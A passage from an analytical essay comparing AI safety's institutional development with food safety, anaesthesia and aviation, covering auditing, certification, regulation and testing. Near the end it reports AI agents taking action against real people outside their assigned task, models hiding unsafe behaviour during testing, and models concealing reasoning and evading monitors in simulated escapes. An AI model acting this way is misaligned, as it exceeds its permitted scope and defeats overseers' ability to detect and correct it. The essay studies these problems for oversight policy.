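where quality is 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one, and the nominal deadline is four weeks. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. The founders think about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

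They admit that editors might favour reviewers they know. The risk is greater in a field as closely connected as the one Ahmed and colleagues described, where the editor judging a review may well be the reviewer's friend. Some experts cannot accept payment, including most staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The journal plans to let them direct the money to a charity.

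One reviewer writes the summary for readers, covering the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience, and the journal publishes it with the paper. Authors who cannot accept the wording may withdraw the paper. Every submission must already be public as a preprint, so the journal mainly helps people decide which papers to trust. This could be useful to funders and researchers in neighbouring fields, who seldom know a forum's regular contributors.

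### What the journal turns away

The editors want results that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a safety protocol with an analysed guarantee. They welcome negative results and rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems. They will normally reject without review any paper that presents a benchmark, a dataset or a test of what a model can do or tends to do, unless it also makes a theoretical or conceptual advance. For now they are also unlikely to review work on governance or security engineering.

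This policy makes sense because developers replace their models every few months, and a paper that reports only one model's score may be out of date before a reviewer finishes reading it. But an auditor who has to examine a model next month needs reliable tests more than theorems. The agricultural chemists had several laboratories try each method before they made it official. The Alignment Journal leaves that kind of testing to others, much as the *Journal of Food Protection* left practical advice to a second journal.

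### A proposed code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for deciding when to believe a safety claim, including independent verification and a structured account of remaining uncertainty. Reviewers, funders or laboratories would score papers on each principle at one of three levels. A separate four-step scale would let researchers withhold dangerous or commercially secret details while disclosing enough for others to check the claim.

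Navaie argues that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, while safety researchers have to show what it will not do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. The second kind of claim requires much stronger evidence. Navaie cites aviation's one-in-a-billion target but proposes no similar number for AI, because researchers have no base rates and no settled list of ways an AI system can fail.

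Navaie checked ten alignment papers to see how far current work falls short. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie concludes that such checks cannot be common, but the sample is too small to be sure. If a fifth of all alignment papers cited one, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 11% of the time. The measure is also a little unfair, because other teams usually replicate a result after the paper is published, too late for the paper to cite the replication. Searching the later literature for replications would be better.

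In a separate trial, Navaie applied the scoring system to eight papers and reports a kappa of 0.79, higher than the 0.61 that the Harvard reviewers reached on adverse events. This suggests scorers can apply the principles consistently, but nobody has yet shown that high-scoring papers are right more often. The code is only a proposal, and a researcher who ignores it faces no penalty unless a journal or funder adopts it.

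### Certificates that nobody has to hold

ISACA, an international association for people who audit computer systems, launched a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification, such as ISACA's own. That year, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, worked with Northeastern University to introduce its Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate, which includes a course and an exam and is meant for people who build, manage or secure AI systems.

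Both credentials are voluntary, like the patient safety certificate. A company can put someone with neither in charge of AI safety, and the White House accord does not require auditors to hold them. ISACA's may still spread faster than the other, because auditors are used to earning qualifications and their clients are used to asking for them. But a good computer auditor who passes an AI exam may not be able to tell whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

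It is also unclear what an examination should cover. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI systems, write standards or train others to do so. The interviewees agreed that the work needs technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience of managing risk.

The interviewees agreed on little else. They named a wide range of methods and meant different things by "evaluation". Those with a finance background thought people should not use "audit" loosely, because in finance it implies set standards and consequences. Others found the word convenient for explaining their services to clients. The interviewees also disagreed about who should accredit auditors.

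Most thought that one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three areas, and that a team should do the work. If they are right, certifying individuals is less useful than approving whole firms, since a firm can hire a lawyer, a statistician and a specialist in biological weapons. Groves and colleagues recommend certificates with separate tracks for different specialisms. This seems sensible, but somebody would still have to check that each audit team has the right mix of specialists.

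Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common each opinion is, and many of the interviewees' examples came from ordinary uses of AI, such as those in finance and housing. Agreement on how to audit a frontier model is probably no greater, because fewer people have done it.

The dispute over who is qualified has also become political. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. That network trained many of the people who know how to test frontier models, and others now distrust them because of it. A credential from a neutral body might help, but most neutral bodies have little experience testing these models.

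### How hard the auditor looked

In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, published *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as an outside examination of a leading developer's safety and security claims that uses non-public information. It proposes four "AI assurance levels" for comparing audits.

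At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time, roughly as the best outside evaluators already do. At higher levels, they get more access, examine the whole organisation as well as its models, and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, they check continuously and thoroughly enough to catch a company trying to deceive them. Governments might want that much certainty before relying on audits to enforce a treaty. AVERI recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general, and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced.

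AVERI's levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the model is. Aviation's software levels, by contrast, depend on how much harm a failure could do. A level 1 audit might approve a model that a level 4 audit would find dangerous, because the level 1 auditors had two weeks and saw only what the company showed them.

The levels would make it harder for a company to present a brief check as a full inspection, but they do not provide the tests. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so an auditor with complete access might still not know what to look for.

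### Laws on outside checks

The most detailed rules on who may evaluate a frontier model are in the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily, but signing is a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could cause harm on a very large scale, signatories must do their own evaluations and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the models.

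A company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is realistic because there are few evaluators, but it could also reward a company for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

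American states began by requiring disclosure. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits. The law he signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and say how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

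Three states acted on AI audits in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on the auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. California created a register of AI auditors and banned anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. A companion law requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for the auditors. Virginia asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors.

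The coalition is an advocacy group that advised on some of these measures, so it has reason to stress their importance. Still, the Illinois law is clearly a regulatory hook, because it makes audits compulsory for developers. California's register is rather like a licence, since it can keep people from working as auditors. But without agreed standards, being on a register is not evidence that an auditor is competent.

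### Six companies promise to hire auditors

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until the White House published a timetable in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee.

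The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they will check are in place. This is not necessarily a mistake, because auditors who start early can point out when a standard is too vague to test. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31.

The accord also does not define a qualified auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord has no rules on independence or conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its safety controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. It could also agree to examine only a few minor risks, and customers might take its report as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

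Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, and would benefit if accreditation became the norm. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by a professional auditor who might also benefit, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both may still be right, because clients who cannot tell a good audit from a bad one will tend to buy the cheaper one, and careful firms will lose business.

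These commentaries are also a claim to jurisdiction, in Abbott's sense. Accountants and cybersecurity assessors know how to examine a company's controls and records, while technical evaluators know how models behave. Desai concedes that neither background is enough alone. The US accountants' professional body has already joined with AIUC to offer a product that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

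| Rule | Outside check | Who is qualified to do it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Evaluation of the riskiest models, with two exceptions | People with expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security |
| California and New York disclosure laws, 2025 | None required | No definition needed |
| Illinois law, 2026 | Audit every year | An independent third party |
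| California auditor laws, 2026 | None required, but auditors must register | Working groups are to develop standards |
| White House accord, 2026 | Each company hires an auditor | No definition |

### Who chooses the referee

Some people think governments should license private verifiers and leave most of the detailed work to them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a version of this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license verifiers that can show their methods achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed verifier. The government would check the verifiers and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

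The best argument for using private verifiers is that governments lack qualified staff. Many federal meat inspectors struggled to judge HACCP plans, and frontier AI is harder to understand than meat processing. A private verifier can pay closer to what AI companies pay and change its tests without waiting for a new regulation. Verifiers would also compete to find better methods. Private accreditation of American hospitals already works in a similar way.

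The obvious objection is that developers would choose their own referees, and would prefer lenient ones. Suppose there are ten licensed verifiers, and each has a 10% chance of passing a model that it ought to fail. If the government assigns one at random, the model has a 10% chance of getting through. If the developer can keep trying until somebody approves, and the verifiers' errors are independent, its chance is

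1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. A rule against second attempts would help, but a developer could still learn from other companies' experience which verifier is the easiest.

Supporters reply that a verifier's reputation is its main asset. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's false accounts. The case is weaker evidence than the coalition suggests, because Andersen approved the accounts despite having an excellent reputation to protect, and its collapse came too late for Enron's shareholders. The auditor who called the Peanut Corporation's plant "superior" also had a reputation to lose.

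*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much assigning auditors at random achieved by itself.

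A state could adopt all of these changes for AI, but the repeated measurements would be the hardest to copy. Two teams can measure the smoke from one chimney and compare their figures, but there is no agreed measurement for most of the risks of a frontier model. Navaie adds that a model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing. Inspectors could more easily repeat the simpler parts of an audit, such as checking whether the company ran the tests it described and whether its security works.

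California has so far enacted a weaker law than the licensing scheme it considered. Groves and colleagues describe an earlier version of the bill, under which the state's attorney general would have certified private bodies to assess AI. The version that became law asks for working groups instead. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors, and the government doesn't license them. By Groves and colleagues' definitions, these would be "second-party" auditors, because a third party has no contract with the company it examines.

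Developers can also control what outsiders see. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the independent evaluations that Anthropic allows will provide meaningful oversight. Licensing verifiers would not solve this problem unless the licence came with a legal right of access.

Members of Congress have proposed giving the government a more direct role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, so developers could not pick lenient ones. The government would have to find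 and keep enough people who understand frontier models, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

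## Which conditions mattered, and which of them AI safety meets

The histories of food safety, patient safety and software reliability suggest five conditions that help a discipline gain institutional standing:

- People accept that the harm is preventable.
- The discipline has a method that ordinary staff can learn, with an effect they can see.
- Its evidence is strong enough for the decision a regulator has to make.
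- A powerful party gains when others adopt the method.
- A rule names the method or a qualified person.

Comparing cases within a field tests this list better than comparing whole fields, because more stays constant. Milk inspectors, surgeons and programmers differ in almost every way.

### Contrasts within each field

| Condition | Anaesthesia against the rest of medicine, 1980s | Canning against other foods, before 1995 | Process assurance against reliability models, aviation |
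|---|---|---|---|
| Harm accepted as preventable | Anaesthesia ahead | Canning ahead | No difference |
| Teachable method with a visible effect | Anaesthesia ahead | Clearest in canning | Both teachable |
| Evidence strong enough for the decision | Weak in both | Stronger in canning | Regulators accepted only process assurance |
| Powerful party that gains | Insurers in both | Canners asked for a rule | Aircraft makers needed a route to certification |
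| Rule naming a method or person | Anaesthesia, from 1986 | Canning, from 1973 | Process assurance |

Anaesthetists' malpractice premiums averaged $18,112 in 1985, according to Medical Economics. Doctors in many other specialties also wanted lower premiums in the 1980s, so high premiums alone cannot explain why anaesthetists moved first. Anaesthetists also had a remedy to offer insurers. An alarm for a loose breathing hose is cheap and easy to use, and it prevents an accident that leads to very large claims. Surgical injuries came from hundreds of different procedures and had no comparable single remedy.

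Some insurers gave discounts to anaesthetists who followed the national monitoring standards, according to *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF). APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* describes a Californian company that was writing the standards into its policies. At Harvard, anaesthetists' premiums fell by 33% in 1989. The risk manager who announced this in APSF's *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses* credited the safety work, though "without benefit of scientific analysis". Pierce, the foundation's president, conceded in *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* that the causes were hotly debated. An insurer could still act on a plausible mechanism, because a wrong guess would cost it only a few discounts.

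In food, HACCP was available to any company from 1971, but for about twenty years only canners had to use it. Canners had two advantages: their trade association wanted a federal rule, and their cookers reliably killed the bacteria. Later rules partly separate the effects of these advantages. Juice makers could always pasteurise, but they had no HACCP rule until 2001. Meat packers got a rule in 1996, soon after their industry began lobbying for regulation, even though they had no reliable way to kill bacteria in raw meat. Industry demand seems to have mattered more for getting a rule, and a reliable way to kill bacteria more for whether the rule worked. Large buyers did not always need a rule, because grocery and restaurant chains could refuse suppliers who had no HACCP plan, and did.

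Aviation offers the clearest comparison, because the same authorities considered both reliability engineering and process assurance for the same aircraft. Neither group of supporters could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, but those who favored process assurance gave officials documents and test results to check, and gave manufacturers a predictable way to get approval. So the evidence a regulator needs depends partly on what the regulator decides to ask for.

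The condition about rules is partly circular, because institutional standing consists partly of such rules. But the high rate of licensing among civil engineers suggests that the rules also have an effect of their own.

### Frickel and Gross's rival account

A well-known sociological theory puts more weight on researchers than on insurers or regulators. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) examine groups of scholars who pursue a research programme despite resistance from their colleagues. They propose that such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the main ideas in their field. Its chances improve if it has money, jobs and prestige, and if members can recruit in places such as laboratories and conferences. Members also have to present their ideas to fit what people in the field already care about.

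This describes anaesthesia well. *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) credits a small, close team of leading anaesthetists and scientists who ran both the foundation and the national society's safety work. Jeffrey Cooper, a member of that team, also praises the insurer's leaders for being willing to push boundaries (Cooper, in *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership*). Less determined people in the same posts might have achieved less.

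The theory fits the other two fields less well. Software reliability engineers had respected researchers at Bell Labs, backing from AT&T and a lively symposium, but their field stayed niche. The milk inspectors had little money or prestige, yet the law came to require food safety methods. Frickel and Gross explain a different outcome, which is how a movement gains prestige and stability among scholars, and software reliability engineers did fairly well at that.

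AI safety has prominent researchers, committed donors and busy forums, so on Frickel and Gross's account it should do well as a research field. That success would not by itself require AI companies to use its methods.

### What three cases cannot prove

Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that Frickel and Gross list favourable conditions without showing how they worked in particular cases. The same objection applies to the five conditions here. A more serious problem is that they were drawn from the same histories used to test them. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 2^5 = 32 combinations, and three contrasts can cover at most six. Several conditions also appeared together in anaesthesia and canning, so their separate effects cannot be determined.

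All three fields also survived long enough to leave journals and histories. A discipline that met every condition and then disappeared would be much harder to find. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), Frickel said that case studies by design do not produce general knowledge, and that he wanted explicitly comparative research. Without such research, the five conditions can indicate where AI safety is likely to have trouble, but not whether it will succeed.

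### AI incidents without a denominator

Public lists of harm from AI already exist. The AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit cases, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The database includes any alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that collects news articles.

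Neither list can give an incident rate, because nobody knows how much people used the systems. If reported incidents with a type of chatbot rise from 50 to 100 in a year while conversations rise from 1 billion to 3 billion, the count doubles but the rate per conversation falls by a third. The count can also rise because journalists have become more interested. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* therefore proposes a model that estimates use from proxies and adjusts for changes in public attention using Google search trends.

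Slow harms rarely appear in such lists. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a reportable event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that so much harm goes unreported that, for most kinds of harm, even a database with some overcounting probably gives a lower bound. A lower bound may show that a problem is large, but not whether it is getting better.

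Investigators also need to know why an incident happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the public databases lack logs of what the system did. Developers can collect these logs, but outsiders cannot study them unless developers share them. The EU's AI Act may help, because it requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

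The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a good example of learning from an incident. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, outside their assigned task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of this work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Like the anaesthetists who studied loose hoses, AISI could improve its practice without estimating how often such incidents happen.

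But the catastrophes that many AI safety researchers worry about most have not happened. Researchers therefore have no cases to count and have to persuade outsiders with arguments, experiments and smaller incidents.

### Testing for rare failures

AI developers can test faster than the aircraft makers in Butler and Finelli's calculation, because they can cheaply run thousands of copies of a model at once. Suppose a developer wants 99% confidence that a model takes a dangerous action in fewer than 1 in a million tasks. By the rule of 4.6 ÷ p, the developer needs 4.6 million tasks without a dangerous action. If each task takes an hour, 10,000 copies can finish them in about 19 days.

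One in a million may be far too often, however. If customers give the model 100 million tasks a day, it could still take 100 dangerous actions a day. To show that it will take fewer than one a year, the developer needs a rate below 1 in 36.5 billion, and therefore

4.6 × 36.5 billion ≈ 168 billion tasks

without a dangerous action. That is 4.6 years of everything its customers ask it to do. The answer is 4.6 years for a service of any size, because a busier service needs a proportionally lower failure rate. Developers replace their models every few months.

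People who rely on such tests usually assume that the tests resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. Both assumptions are also doubtful for AI agents. If testers notice only half of the dangerous actions, they need twice as many tasks. If they cannot recognise one kind of dangerous action, they will not find it however many tasks they run. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) describes an urgent need for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI.

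As in aviation, regulators could accept evidence about the developer's work instead. But the aviation standard specifies what an official should check, and AI evaluators have few standards like it. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, the evaluator Rumman Chowdhury says she always has to help clients define what "good" means. Shea Brown, who runs an auditing firm, adds that agents are the hardest systems to test because they can encounter so many situations.

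### Methods that may expire

Monitoring is probably the nearest thing AI safety has to HACCP's checks during production. A second AI model reads an agent's actions, and often its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. If the monitor detects something harmful, it can block the action, much as a cannery operator holds back a batch. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

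On 2 December 2026 AISI reported that monitoring AI systems was becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

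Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion. It found that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also make it better at controlling what it writes. The researchers acknowledge that these abilities are imperfect signs of trouble, because a model that can hide its reasoning might not do so. But OpenAI relies on monitoring when it argues that its own systems are safe, so it had reason to hope for a different result.

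Canners can still use what bacteriologists learned about spores in the 1920s, because improving a canned food does not make the bacteria harder to kill. In AI, some changes that make models more capable also weaken a check on them, such as reading their reasoning. A course on that technique could be out of date within a year or two, and a law that named it might require companies to keep using it after it had stopped working.

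AI safety has made more progress on rules than on methods. Illinois already requires yearly audits of frontier developers, but the people who would do the audits still disagree about what an audit is. In food safety, the rule for canners came only after Pillsbury had a method to teach the inspectors.

### Insurers, buyers and investors

Harvard based its anaesthesia standards partly on 13 years of malpractice losses, and AI insurers have nothing comparable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies standard criteria for whether insurers can cover a risk, including that losses happen by chance, that insurers can estimate their likelihood and size, and that the largest possible loss is limited. Ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong advice, may meet these criteria as claims accumulate, but a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would not, because nobody can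 estimate its probability and the damage could exceed any insurer's funds.

One response is to require developers to buy insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this would lead to either a mutual insurer owned by the developers or a pool of insurers. Either could bring safety research and risk expertise into one place. Harvard's hospitals insured themselves in a similar way, so the people who paid for accidents could also press for better practice.

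But the hospitals had a steady flow of claims to learn from and could afford most of them. A mutual with half a dozen AI developers might wait years for a large claim and then receive one that bankrupts it. The paper accepts that governments may have to cover the worst losses and warns that a badly designed guarantee would encourage companies to take more risks.

Large buyers could act sooner. Businesses spent $37 billion on AI in 2025, according to Fathom, and those it interviewed wanted independent evidence that their systems were trustworthy. But they may not ask for the right evidence. A restaurant chain cares whether its supplier's beef is safe because its customers eat it. A bank that buys an AI model wants it to handle accounts correctly, but has little reason to pay for a check on whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon.

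AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, has also discussed pressure from investors (Rozenshtein and Brundage, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, 2026). Investors could apply it only if they knew what went wrong. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It covers only companies that file with the commission, so it omits OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. When a company disclosed nothing relevant, the study could not distinguish an incident that cost nothing from one whose cost the company had not disclosed.

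Even well-informed shareholders have less to fear from a very large accident than the public does, because they can lose only what they invested. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), business pressure led Boeing, which had public shareholders, to suppress much of the safety work on a new part of the 737 MAX.

### Whether AI safety is a kind of safety engineering

These comparisons are useful only if AI resembles older technologies in the ways that matter. Dobbe (2025) thinks it does in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. Like Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, Dobbe treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers. For example, someone can use a facial recognition program that works perfectly to persecute a minority. Pilots can fly safely even when a weather model is wrong, because they receive new measurements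 and know how to react. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it.

The best reply is that some dangers come with a model wherever people use it. If a model can help design a dangerous virus, its developer has to decide, before knowing who will use it, whether to release it. Dobbe could fairly answer that restrictions on access are part of the system too, but the developer still has to test the model to decide how strict to make them.

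*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers selected from nearly 2,800 candidates. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data. Other common subjects were deliberate attacks on models and keeping a learning system within safe limits. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this work as a natural extension of reliability engineering, control theory and computer security. They also argue that treating AI safety as a concern about human extinction puts off researchers who don't share that concern.

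The review's method favours this conclusion, though. Its search was mainly for peer-reviewed papers and left out forum discussions, where much of the work on extinction risks appeared. The search also ended in November 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. The review acknowledges most of these limits. It shows that a large part of AI safety resembles older engineering, but provides less evidence about the part most likely to differ.

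In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) accept that much of AI safety uses engineering methods but object to defining the field that way. They would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. A definition based on engineering methods would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training. They add that safety engineers have never dealt with anything like harm from autonomous AI agents.

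Dobbe's supporters have a good answer on licensing, since Leveson's idea of system safety already includes law, politics and the licensing of critical staff. They could also call the work on power-seeking an early form of hazard analysis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate this kind of answer. They argue that if safety engineering can include any method that reduces harm, calling AI safety a branch of it adds nothing. The dispute is then mainly about which researchers get funding and government attention. Whichever side is right, an AI developer can adopt the HACCP practice of checking critical steps.

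The more practical disagreement is about whether AI is too new for older lessons to apply. Kroll and colleagues reject that view, which they attribute to writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They point out that Boeing defended the new 737 MAX system by citing its record on a military tanker, although the system worked differently on the airliner. An AI company could make the same mistake by assuming that a model with a good record in customer service will be safe controlling a power station. Human organisations will build and run AI systems, so they can repeat old mistakes with a new technology.

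This argument is persuasive about organisations but less so about the technology. A faulty flight control system does not evade its inspectors, whereas AISI is already testing models that can evade a monitor when told to. Kroll and colleagues also dismiss questions about hypothetical future systems as a distraction, but aircraft designers routinely plan for failures that have never happened, and AI developers have at least as much reason to.

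AI also differs from food in having few frontier developers. Researchers cannot compare hundreds of AI developers as they did intensive care units, and an auditor that offends one client may lose a large share of its income. Aviation is a closer precedent, since two companies make most of the world's large airliners and regulators still have to approve each new type. A regulator can watch six companies more closely than thousands of fish processors, but it will depend on those companies for much of its information, as Boeing's regulators did.

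Rapid change may be the hardest difference to overcome. Fathom argues that standards bodies, accreditation and independence rules should carry over from older kinds of auditing, but that most of the techniques will not. Engineers can reply that food regulators made each company study its own process rather than trying to list every hazard in advance, and that seafood processors have to repeat their analysis at least once a year. An AI developer would have to repeat it for every new model and check each time that its monitors could still catch what they caught before.
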